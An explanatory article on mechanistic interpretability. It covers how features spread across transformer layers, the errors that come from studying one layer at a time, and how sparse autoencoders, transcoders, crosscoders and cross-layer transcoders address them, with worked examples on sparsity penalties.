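# Errors from studying one layer at a time when a language model's computation is spread across many layers

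## Layers, features and what it means to study one layer at a time

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Almost all such models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the network represents about the text, which layers represent it, and how the network gets from these representations to an output.

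Many of the field's common tools work on one layer at a time. For example, a researcher records the numbers that the model computes at layer 20 and searches them for something recognisable. But the architecture doesn't confine a computation to one layer. A model may compute a fact early and carry it through later layers, assemble it over several layers, or turn it into something else partway through. A researcher who studies each layer separately can then count one fact many times, or miss one that no single layer contains in full. How these errors arise depends on how layers pass information to each other.

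### The residual stream

For each token, the model keeps a running vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up before the first layer. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens' vectors, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the information already in the token's own vector. Each block reads the running vector, computes an output and adds it to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

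Since every block only adds, the stream after layer ℓ is a sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out in full. In slightly shortened notation:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are the vectors that the two blocks of layer k added. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling that comes before each block.)

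No term in this sum overwrites another. Layer 3's output is still in the stream at layer 30 unless a layer in between has added its negative, so layer 30 can read it directly. Such cancelling does seem to happen. Elhage and colleagues found MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which would delete what the neuron reads, and they suggest that these neurons free up space. Space is scarce because an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, 25 MLPs have written into the same vector, with a total of a hundred neurons per dimension.

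### Features, latents and superposition

A feature is a property of the input or planned output that the model represents, for example that the text is in French, that the current word names a city, or that the next word should be "Denmark". Researchers usually look for features as directions in the space of possible activations, which are the numbers the model computes on a given text. The further the residual stream extends along the "Denmark" direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues require a structure not only to correlate with the property but also to causally affect how the model expresses it. They add that finding one such direction does not rule out others. For example, a single direction in the residual stream can steer a model towards or away from refusing a request, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways, in other layers, that nobody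 has identified.

Superposition is the storing of more features than a space has dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions and no more, so beyond that number some directions must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the resulting interference. If the stream is a sum of unit-length directions $w_j$, each scaled by the value $f_j$ of its feature, then a reading along direction $w_i$ gives

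$$f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \, \langle w_i, w_j \rangle$$

and the second term is contamination. Suppose the directions for "Denmark" and "Norway" have an overlap of 0.2. A text about Norway alone, at strength 10, then produces a "Denmark" reading of 2. Models can live with this as long as few features are present at once. That large language models do store features this way remains a hypothesis. Its main support is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such mixed neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for every feature.

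### Probes, ablations and dictionaries

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to read one specific property from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, that is evidence that the activations contain information about the property. In an ablation, researchers remove a component of the model, or a direction from its activations, and measure what changes, which can give evidence that the information they removed matters to the model's behavior.

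Both require a researcher to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a dictionary that rebuilds one layer's activations from a few active units:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc} h_\ell + b_{enc}), \quad \hat{h}_\ell = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec}, \quad \text{minimising } \|h_\ell - \hat{h}_\ell\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, one learned unit of the dictionary. The matching column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. There are many more latents than dimensions.

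The last term is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to each latent's activation. Training therefore keeps a latent active only where it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty, so a typical token ends up with a small set of active latents. Without the penalty, a dictionary much wider than the layer could copy the activations perfectly and reveal nothing about them. Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active per token, low, but they can't use it directly in gradient-based training because its slope is zero almost everywhere. The penalty they use instead also shrinks the activations of latents that should be active. Some later designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest activations.

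The terms "latent" and "feature" should be kept distinct, which the literature does not always do. Shi and colleagues call the learned units latents because, they argue, research has to establish that a learned unit matches a feature of the model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call the learned units features because, in their view, the word better describes the units' role in a computation.

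A per-layer transcoder (PLT) has the same architecture and a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's input $x_\ell$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc} x_\ell + b_{enc}), \quad \hat{y}_\ell = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec}, \quad \text{minimising } \|\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell) - \hat{y}_\ell\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

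An SAE describes what is present at one place in the model, while a PLT describes what one MLP does. In a small blind comparison, PLT latents were about as easy to interpret as SAE latents. Dunefsky and colleagues examined layer 15 of Pythia-410M, a small open model, and judged 41 of 50 PLT latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE latents.

### Three studies of layer 20

Layer-local analysis is any method that reads, decomposes or changes one layer without modelling how it relates to the others. Three typical studies of layer 20 show which questions such methods leave unanswered.

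Suppose a probe at layer 20 can tell almost without error whether a text concerns Denmark. This shows that the information is readable at layer 20, but not which layer wrote it or whether any later layer uses it. The probe's success is weaker evidence of use than it may seem, because even networks with random, untrained weights make a broad range of input properties readable to a linear probe, as Shi and colleagues point out.

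Suppose an SAE trained on layer 20 has a latent that fires on texts about Denmark. The SAE receives $h_{20}$, the sum of everything the first 20 layers have added, and its equation has no term for which layer a contribution came from. So the latent may reflect computation done in layer 20 or in an earlier layer, such as layer 2.

An ablation at layer 20 gives causal evidence, but the term covers two different experiments. Deleting the output of layer 20's MLP tests what that MLP contributes. Deleting the "Denmark" direction from the residual stream at layer 20 tests everything that has accumulated along that direction so far. A large effect in the second experiment and none in the first would mean that the feature came from elsewhere. A weak effect is harder to interpret. In 2023 experiments reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues ablated one neuron that detects French text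 in a model of 70 million parameters, which raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by 8%. Ablating one such neuron in a model of 6.9 billion parameters raised the loss by 0.2%. The larger model depends far less on its neuron, even though that neuron also detects French.

Per-layer transcoders are a borderline case under this definition. Researchers train each one separately on a single layer, but Dunefsky and colleagues then connect them across layers by multiplying a latent's activation by the dot product of its decoder vector (the direction it writes) and the encoder vector of a latent in a later layer (the direction that latent reads).

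### Five ways for a computation to extend over layers

Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", an analogy whose answer is Denmark. Suppose a researcher studies a 40-layer model on this prompt and finds a "Denmark" feature at layer 20. The feature could have arisen in at least five ways. The layer numbers below are invented.

In the simplest case, the MLP of layer 12 writes a "Denmark" vector into the residual stream and no later layer changes it. This is persistence, where a feature is written once and remains present at later layers. A probe at layer 20 succeeds even though that layer contributes nothing to the feature, and a probe at layer 13 or 35 would succeed too.

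Drift is a change across layers in the direction that represents a given feature. Suppose layers 13 to 19 respond to the "Denmark" vector by adding a second vector, equally long and perpendicular to the first. The sum points 45 degrees away from the original vector. A probe along the original direction still gives the same reading, apart from rescaling, because the sum contains the first vector. If a layer also cancels the first vector, the probe no longer detects the feature, even though the second vector still represents it.

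Measurements suggest that real features only partly keep their direction from layer to layer. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) tracked features through an 18-layer model with a crosscoder, a dictionary of latents shared by several layers. Most directions were far more stable than chance would predict, yet they shifted substantially even across layers where the feature stayed strong. The kind of feature also matters. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), the similarity between the model's first two layers was 10.7 standard deviations above that of random pairs for latents that respond to one particular token, and 4.0 above for latents that respond to several unrelated things. These scores rule out coincidence in both groups, but they don't measure how far a direction turned.

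An amplification chain is a series of layers that each strengthen a feature already present. For example, layer 12 might write a weak "Denmark" vector, which layer 13 reads and strengthens, and so on up to layer 19. Using per-layer transcoders on the Copenhagen prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven that consisted entirely of "Copenhagen" latents, each activating the next. "Copenhagen" latents also activated a "Denmark" latent, after which the "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" groups reinforced each other.

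In cross-layer superposition, several layers jointly compute one feature, each supplying part of it roughly in parallel. For example, the MLPs of layers 12, 13 and 14 might all read "Copenhagen" and "a country comes next", and each add a third of the "Denmark" vector. Layer 13 does not need layer 12's third to produce its own. Lindsey and colleagues argue that the residual stream makes this natural, since two successive layers that add to one sum are "almost parallel branches", and a deep model has more layers than many computations have steps. They saw features grow gradually over many layers, as the idea predicts. They concede that amplification, which has a different causal structure, would produce the same growth, and that only an analysis of the circuits could distinguish the two.

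A multi-step circuit is a computation in which a later layer reads a feature written by an earlier layer and produces a different feature from it. For example, layer 8 writes "Copenhagen", layer 12 turns it into "Denmark", and layer 18 turns that into "say Denmark", a feature of the planned output. These are three related but distinct features, though a carelessly designed probe at layer 20 may respond to "say Denmark" as readily as to "Denmark".

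A tool restricted to layer 20 can return the same result in all five cases, that "Denmark" is present. Suppose the researcher now deletes the output of layer 12's MLP, no other layer compensates for the loss, and the researcher looks at layer 20 again.

| History | "Denmark" at layer 20 after the deletion | What the analysis should do |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Gone | Count the feature once and credit layer 12 |
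| Drift | Gone | Match the changing directions before comparing or editing layers |
| Amplification chain | Gone or very weak | Treat it as one feature, but keep a record of what each layer adds |
| Cross-layer superposition | Weaker by about a third | Fit the contributing layers jointly |
| Multi-step circuit | Gone, and "say Denmark" with it | Keep the features and the steps between them apart |

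The deletion distinguishes cross-layer superposition from the other four histories but barely distinguishes those four from one another. Telling them apart requires measuring the vector's direction, its strength and the texts on which it appears at several layers. A wrong guess does harm because the remedies conflict. For example, merging latents across layers is right for persistence but would erase the steps of a multi-step circuit. Real computations can also combine the histories. The Copenhagen example has chains of amplification before and after a step from city to country.

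### One feature, many latents

When researchers train a separate dictionary on every layer, a feature that persists across several layers appears in the dictionary for each of them. Lindsey and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that fits the Denmark example. Two features, here "Copenhagen" and "a country comes next", are present at five successive layers. Two MLPs combine them into a third feature, "Denmark", which is present at the last three of those layers. Per-layer SAEs produce 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents for these three features, and most of the arrows between the latents show only that a feature at one layer is still present at the next.

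In feature splitting across depth, dictionaries trained on different layers recover one feature as several latents. But "feature splitting" on its own usually refers to a change within a single dictionary. When researchers enlarge an SAE, several narrower latents may replace one latent. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a latent for "bank" becomes one for investment banks and another for river banks. These narrower latents fire on different texts, and a smaller dictionary would merge them again. Latents split across depth fire on much the same texts, and their number grows with the number of layers. Even with one flawless dictionary per layer, and no splitting inside any of them, a persistent feature in a forty-layer model would be listed up to forty times.

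### Three views

Researchers have responded in three ways. Some analyse layers together, using crosscoders or cross-layer transcoders, so that a feature appears once however many layers it spans. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Others analyse layers separately and connect the results afterwards, because a single latent spanning several layers can hide steps that the model takes. A third group decomposes the weights instead of the activations, looking for components that each do one job, possibly across several layers.

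Researchers disagree about whether a "Denmark" feature at layer 12 and a "Denmark" feature at layer 20 are the same feature, and what evidence would settle it. They also disagree about faithfulness, the degree to which a description shows the steps the model takes and not only its outputs. This matters because the shortest description of a computation may leave out steps that people need to find for an intervention or a safety audit. Finally, they disagree about how much extra computing is worth using to analyze layers jointly.

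## The case for studying layers together

Training adjusts all of a model's layers at once to reduce the model's prediction error. Suppose the MLPs of layers 12 and 13 could both write the "Denmark" vector in time for the layers that read it. The prediction error would be the same whether one of them wrote the whole vector or each wrote half. So the training objective doesn't favour keeping a feature inside one layer. Researchers at Anthropic built the argument for studying layers together on this observation during 2024.

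In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They believed that many features of large models are "smeared" across layers. They placed the SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, partly to reduce this problem and partly because the stream is smaller than an MLP's set of neurons, so working with it takes less compute. If layers 5, 6 and 7 each supply part of a feature, the parts have added up in the stream by layer 8, and an SAE there can find the whole feature. But if later layers supply some of the parts, the feature is still incomplete at the middle layer, and Templeton and colleagues thought such features were impossible to interpret properly. An SAE on the residual stream also doesn't show how an MLP computes a feature. That requires a dictionary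 for the MLP's own output, such as a per-layer transcoder, which captures only the part of the feature that MLP contributes.

In July 2024, Chris Olah, a co-author of that paper, listed five remaining obstacles to a mechanistic understanding of neural networks in "The Next Five Hurdles", an essay in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. Olah wrote that superposition itself would have been the most important problem a year earlier, but dictionaries had since made a lot of progress on it. Cross-layer superposition was one of the five remaining obstacles. In October, Lindsey and colleagues proposed the crosscoder as a way to deal with cross-layer superposition.

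### How one computation can occupy several layers

That layers can share a computation follows from the form of an MLP. Its output is a sum with one term per neuron (leaving out a constant):

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_n v_n \, \mathrm{ReLU}(u_n \cdot x + b_n)$$

Neuron n in an MLP reads the residual stream x along the direction $u_n$ and writes to it along the direction $v_n$. Moving half of the neurons to the next layer's MLP leaves the total written to the stream unchanged, as long as the moved neurons read the same values as before. They will if the neurons left behind write only in directions perpendicular to the ones the moved neurons read. A model that keeps the inputs and outputs of a computation in separate parts of the stream could therefore spread the neurons of one MLP over ten layers, in any arrangement, and get exactly the same sum. This ignores layer normalisation and assumes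 that the attention blocks in between don't change the inputs. An SAE on the stream after the fifth of those layers would receive half-computed outputs.

Two successive layers are almost parallel branches, except that the second can use the first's output. A one-step computation doesn't need that connection. Some networks, such as the image classifier InceptionV1, have literal parallel branches, and researchers already train one dictionary on those branches together. Lindsey and colleagues propose doing the same for layers.

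The construction proves only that a split is possible, but small networks can also learn one in training. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a toy network that has to compute a function of each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, spread across two successive MLPs. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the trained network uses neurons from both layers to compute single functions. Because the network was designed to have too few neurons, training favors solutions that use all the neurons available. A language model has a similar shortage if the superposition hypothesis is right, but it also has thousands of neurons in each layer, so we can't infer from the toy network how often a large model splits a feature.

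The evidence from language models is less direct. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) compares a shallower model with a deeper one, layer by layer. The layers match along a diagonal, so a layer in the shallow model corresponds to one at about the same relative depth in the deep model. The paper concludes that deeper models spread the same kind of computation over more layers, in smaller steps, and use the second half of the network to refine the next-token prediction. This supports the premise that models have more layers than steps, but it is only weak evidence for cross-layer superposition, because an amplification chain of small successive steps would produce the same diagonal.

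### The crosscoder

A crosscoder computes one set of latents from several layers and rebuilds each of those layers from that set. In the notation of the SAE, where $h_\ell$ stands for the activations at layer ℓ:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{enc}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{enc}\Big), \quad \hat{h}_\ell = W_{dec}^{\ell}\, z + b_{dec}^{\ell}$$

Every layer has its own encoder matrix, and the encoder adds up what it reads from all the layers before ReLU sets negative results to zero. Every layer also has its own decoder matrix. In an 18-layer model, a "Denmark" latent therefore has one activation $z_i$ on a given token and 18 decoder vectors $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$, which can differ in direction and in length. Training minimises

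$$\sum_{\ell} \|h_\ell - \hat{h}_\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_{\ell} \|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over the layers. The second is the sparsity penalty, which sums each latent's activation multiplied by the total length of its decoder vectors. Without the lengths, training could reduce the penalty and keep the same reconstruction by shrinking the activations and stretching the decoder vectors to match. The sparsity weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the reconstruction error.

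An SAE is a crosscoder with one layer. In 2021, Yun and colleagues fitted a dictionary to all layers of a model at once, with the same direction for a feature at every layer. If a feature's direction changed between layers, that dictionary would need several latents to represent it. A crosscoder allows the direction to change, and treats representations at different layers as one feature if they are active on the same texts.

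The benefit is clearest in the Copenhagen example, where per-layer SAEs need 13 latents to represent three features. Suppose a researcher draws an arrow wherever one latent contributes to another. "Copenhagen" and "a country comes next" are each present at five layers, so each has four arrows linking its latents from one layer to the next. "Denmark" is present at three layers and has two such arrows. The two MLPs that combine the inputs add two arrows each, for a total of 14. Ten of these show only that a feature is still present one layer later. An ideal crosscoder has three latents and two arrows, from "Copenhagen" to "Denmark" and from "a country comes next" to "Denmark". However, Lindsey and colleagues constructed this example by hand, and whether a trained crosscoder comes close to the ideal depends on the penalty.

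### How the penalty decides what a dictionary finds

Duplicate latents are a nuisance, but a dictionary can also miss a feature altogether. Suppose the MLPs of layers 12 to 15 each write a vector of length 0.3 in the "Denmark" direction whenever the text concerns Denmark. A researcher trains a separate dictionary on each MLP's output, with a sparsity weight of 0.8. To keep the arithmetic short, let the "Denmark" latent have an activation of 1 on such texts, so that training has only to choose the length s of its decoder vector. At each layer, training minimises

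$$(0.3 - s)^2 + 0.8\,s$$

Starting from s = 0, a small increase in s lowers the error at a rate of 0.6 and raises the penalty at a rate of 0.8. No increase in s lowers their sum, so s stays at 0. All four dictionaries drop the feature, although the MLPs together write a vector of length 1.2.

Now let one latent cover all four MLPs. One natural penalty joins its four decoder vectors end to end into a single long vector and charges for the length of that. By Pythagoras the length is $\sqrt{4s^2} = 2s$, so training minimises

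$$4(0.3 - s)^2 + 1.6\,s$$

The minimum is at s = 0.1, so the shared latent keeps the feature, but at only a third of its true strength at each layer. The crosscoder loss above instead penalises the sum of the four lengths, 4s. Training then minimises $4(0.3 - s)^2 + 3.2\,s$. This is four times the single-layer expression, so its minimum is also at s = 0 and the crosscoder drops the feature too.

If N layers each write a vector of length a, the summed penalty keeps the feature only when a is greater than λ/2, for any N. The joined penalty keeps it when a is greater than $\lambda/(2\sqrt{N})$. With λ = 0.8, the first threshold is always 0.4, while the second is 0.2 for four layers and 0.1 for sixteen. Recovering a weak, spread-out feature therefore requires both training on several layers at once and a penalty that is lower when the same total length is divided among more layers.

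This conclusion needs two qualifications. First, the arithmetic assumes that the feature's presence is already known, and a crosscoder has an advantage in detecting it. Its encoder adds up four readings of "Denmark", so if the interference from other features differs from layer to layer, part of it averages out. If the interference is independent and equal in size at each layer, four readings double the signal-to-noise ratio. Second, the four contributions accumulate in the residual stream. The "Denmark" vector there would have lengths of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 after the four MLPs, and an SAE on the stream with the same sparsity weight would keep lengths of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. So using the residual stream, as Templeton and colleagues did, does recover the feature in this case. But the SAEs would show "Denmark" appearing at layer 13, even though layer 12 had contributed just as much.

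The penalty also affects whether a crosscoder merges duplicates. Suppose each of the three features in the Copenhagen example has an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of length 1 at every layer where it is present. The summed penalty is 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 for three shared latents and also 13 for thirteen single-layer latents, so the loss does not favor the shared ones. The limited number of latents still pushes a crosscoder towards sharing, since each merger frees latents for other features. The joined penalty is $\sqrt{5} + \sqrt{5} + \sqrt{3}$, or about 6.2, for the shared latents and still 13 for the separate ones.

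The joined penalty can lead training to merge different features. For example, one feature at layer 8 and another at layer 12 might be active on the same tokens. As separate latents of length 1, they would add 2 to the penalty, but as one latent they would add only 1.4, so training would merge them even if layer 12 computes the second feature from the first. Lindsey and colleagues used the summed version in all their experiments. It makes a crosscoder's loss comparable with the total loss of a set of SAEs, whereas the joined version would lower the loss just for spreading a latent over layers. They also recommend the summed version for finding features specific to one layer or one model. The joined version gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of latents active across the whole model.

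The best evidence that these choices affect real results comes from crosscoders that compare two models. Such a crosscoder has one decoder vector per model instead of one per layer. If a latent's vector for the original model has length zero, the latent looks like a feature that further training introduced. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested this interpretation on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and its chat version. With the summed penalty, they found 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model. When they measured how much of the original model's activations each of these latents could explain, most turned out not to be specific to the chat model.

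Minder and colleagues trace the mistakes to two properties of the loss, both of which follow from the arithmetic above. First, the summed penalty can remove a feature from one model's side. Suppose a feature has length 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the original. With a sparsity weight of 0.8, the summed penalty reduces these lengths to 0.6 and 0, while the joined penalty would leave about 0.62 and 0.19. Second, the summed penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones, so the crosscoder can describe a shared feature twice, with different latents for the two models. They tested a remedy called BatchTopK, which has no penalty on lengths and instead keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents in each batch of text. A shared latent takes up only one of these places, while two separate latents take up two, so BatchTopK favours sharing. A BatchTopK crosscoder with the same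 L0 of 100 showed almost none of either error. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that latents exclusive to one model also tend to be active on many tokens and to respond to several unrelated things.

Both errors should carry over from models to layers, because the loss has the same form. If so, a decoder vector of length zero at layer 5 would be poor evidence that the feature is absent there. It is harder to predict how much the choice of penalty matters in a given case. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Hansen describes trying summed lengths while training cross-layer transcoders for the Qwen 3 models. This made little difference to how L0, the number of active latents, varied between layers, but the decoder vectors varied more in length, which made the rest of the penalty harder to calibrate. Comparing the number of active latents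 doesn't show whether the two penalties found the same features.

### Which layers a latent may read

The crosscoder defined above is acausal. Its encoder reads every layer and its decoder rebuilds every layer, so activity at layer 17 can determine whether a latent is active, and that latent then helps rebuild layer 5. In the model, nothing at layer 17 can influence layer 5 on the same token. An acausal crosscoder can describe which features the layers have in common, but its latents don't correspond to steps the model could take in order. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also describe versions that restrict what a latent may read.

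| Form | What a latent reads | What it rebuilds or predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All layers | All layers |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | One layer | Only what the model computes after the point of reading |

The middle row describes the weakly causal design they tested. The main example of the last row is the cross-layer transcoder, whose latents predict only MLP outputs. The meaning of "causal" varies between papers. Barez and colleagues call a crosscoder causal if it reads only from the layer in question and earlier ones, while *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses the word for crosscoders that predict later layers from earlier ones.

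The causal forms let a researcher trace a computation in fewer steps. Suppose one latent reads at layer 1 and supplies a vector at layer 10 that activates a second latent, which reads there. The researcher can draw one arrow from the first latent to the second. With per-layer SAEs, the same link would run through near-identical latents at each layer in between. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the shorter account probably differs from what happens in the model, which may well use those intermediate layers.

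Attention is also a difficulty for strictly causal crosscoders. A latent reads one token's vector at one layer, so it cannot predict the information that an attention block brings in from other tokens. One possible solution is to record the model's attention pattern on a given prompt and hold it fixed, so that information moves between tokens linearly. Another is to use weakly causal crosscoders for the outputs of attention blocks and strictly causal ones for the MLPs.

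### The 18-layer experiment

To test the assumption that layers have much in common, Lindsey and colleagues trained one acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at all layers of an 18-layer model. For comparison, they trained 18 SAEs, one per layer, with the same sparsity weight. They rescaled the activations so that each layer counted about equally, and they searched for the best number of latents for each compute budget.

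With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss than the SAEs. The summed penalty is no lower when a feature is spread across layers, so the gain came from using one latent to cover several layers, which freed latents for other features. The experiment is therefore good evidence of redundancy between layers, but a poor test of whether a crosscoder recovers features too weak for any single layer's dictionary. This is because the contributions of successive MLPs add up on the residual stream, so a feature like the four MLPs' "Denmark" becomes strong enough there for ordinary SAEs to find.

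The crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss at large budgets. Each of its latents has an encoder and a decoder vector for all 18 layers, so training a crosscoder with 10,000 latents takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each. If all layers contained the same features, 10,000 shared latents could replace the 180,000 separate ones with the same compute. The crosscoder would need 180,000 latents, and 18 times the compute, if no two layers had a feature in common. The measured factor of about two is much closer to the first case, though this comparison is rough.

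The crosscoder has a larger advantage when researchers count the latents needed to describe everything in the model on one token. They have to add up the active latents of all 18 SAEs, but they count each crosscoder latent only once. Lindsey and colleagues found that the crosscoder needed far fewer active latents for a given reconstruction error. They show this in a plot, and a set of reader's notes titled *Crosscoder* puts the difference at 15 to 40 times. Merging latents across layers can save at most a factor of 18 in an 18-layer model, so merging alone is unlikely to explain the top of that range. In principle, researchers could get the same saving by training SAEs first and then grouping latents that are active on the same texts. Lindsey and colleagues expected this to be difficult in practice because randomness in training affects which latents an SAE learns.

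In a random sample of 50 latents, they then found that most had their longest decoder vector at one layer and shorter ones on either side. The lengths sometimes fell abruptly but often declined gradually, and many latents kept a substantial length across most or all of the model. The summed penalty removes short vectors first, so it may have made some of these latents look more local than the features are. The lengths could also make features look less local than they are, because they show where a latent contributes to the reconstruction, not which layers determine whether it is active. *fmxcoders* reports that in standard crosscoders, only one or two layers on average determine whether a latent is active.

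Lindsey and colleagues tried crosscoders limited to windows of layers, from one layer wide up to all 18. The loss improved roughly in proportion to the width of the window, and there was no width beyond which the improvement failed to justify the extra compute. A windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller full crosscoder trained with the same compute. One would expect these results if features differ widely in how many layers they span. If most features had spanned, say, five layers, five-layer windows would have been a good compromise between SAEs and a full crosscoder.

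The weakly causal crosscoder used compute slightly less efficiently than SAEs and slightly more efficiently than the acausal crosscoder. But it needed three to four times as many latents as the acausal crosscoder to perform equally well. Lindsey and colleagues thought that a faster implementation, which skips the decoder vectors of inactive latents, might let the weakly causal version train with less compute than the SAEs. They did not systematically test how interpretable any of these latents were, and reported only their impression that crosscoder latents were about as easy to interpret as SAE latents.

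Latents also differed in how their decoder vectors changed direction across layers. One latent's vector changed direction about as quickly as it shrank, another's hardly changed direction while the latent was strong, and a third's changed direction rapidly even though the latent stayed strong throughout the model. A feature that remained in the residual stream after one layer wrote it would keep its direction, so persistence alone can't explain the crosscoder results.

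A smaller experiment suggests how drift arises. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder to read the residual stream just before one MLP and to reconstruct both the stream and the MLP's output. The latents fell into three clear groups: some appeared only in the stream, some only in the MLP's output, and some in both. Those found only in the output are features that the MLP newly computes. For example, one was active on words expressing uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were latents for the individual words. For the latents found in both, the directions before and after the MLP were only weakly similar on average. MLPs seem to pass on many features without changing their meaning, but write them along a different direction.

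Larger models seem to use their additional layers for new computations as well as for spreading out the work of smaller models. In another early experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size, and grouped the layers by the latents they shared. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers another. The middle layers of the smallest model were grouped separately from those of the two larger models, which suggests that new kinds of representation appear there as models grow. Layers used for new computations aren't available for spreading out old ones, so this limits how far the argument from surplus layers can go.

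None of these results establishes cross-layer superposition, because an amplification chain would make a latent's decoder vectors grow just as gradually, as Lindsey and colleagues concede. The crosscoder was trained on the residual stream, so its decoder vectors show how much of the feature has accumulated by each layer, but not whether layer 13 needed layer 12's contribution to make its own. Two years later, Shi and colleagues still describe both explanations as open. They also found no published limit on how many features several layers can represent jointly, although such limits exist for a single layer, so researchers cannot yet predict from theory how much cross-layer superposition to expect.

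## Tracing computations with cross-layer transcoders

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues published a method for tracing how features affect one another, which crosscoders don't show. They replace a model's MLPs with a dictionary whose features can each write to many layers, then draw a graph of how the active features produce a single output. They developed the method on an 18-layer research model and also applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger commercial model.

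### The dictionary

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a set of latents for every layer that has an MLP. The latents at layer ℓ read that MLP's input $x_\ell$. The CLT then predicts the MLP's output from the latents at layer ℓ and all earlier layers:

$$z^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell x_\ell), \quad \hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell} z^k$$

JumpReLU leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Each latent has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for every layer it can write to. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, so a latent at the first MLP has 17 decoder vectors and a latent at the last has one. A PLT is the special case in which each latent writes only to its own layer.

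Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \|y_\ell - \hat{y}_\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\left(c\, \|W_{dec,i}^\ell\|\, z_i^\ell\right)$$

where $y_\ell$ is the MLP's true output, c is a constant, and $\|W_{dec,i}^\ell\|$ is the same length as in the joined penalty for crosscoders, that of all the latent's decoder vectors end to end. The tanh rises almost in proportion at first and then levels off at 1. A strongly active latent therefore adds about λ to the loss, however strong it is and however many layers it writes to. For such latents, the penalty is close to a count of how many are active.

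The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token, and had an error of 21.7%.

These averages can hide large differences between layers. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained much smaller CLTs on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. When they allowed ten active latents per layer, the unexplained share of the variance was 5–12% in the first few layers and more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. They then fixed only the total, at 360 active latents, and let the number in each layer vary. Most of layers 10 to 22 had 12 to 14 active latents each, while the last layer had 0.9 on average because latents from earlier layers already rebuilt part of its output. This reduced the unexplained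 share in layers 15 to 19 by less than two percentage points. Ameisen and colleagues found most of the abstract latents in the middle layers, so a CLT may be least complete in the layers where researchers most need it.

### Replacing the MLPs

Replacing the MLPs with a trained CLT gives a replacement model. It runs like the original, except that at each layer it adds the CLT's prediction $\hat{y}_\ell$ to the residual stream instead of the MLP's output. Each layer's input then includes the errors from earlier layers, so the errors can compound.

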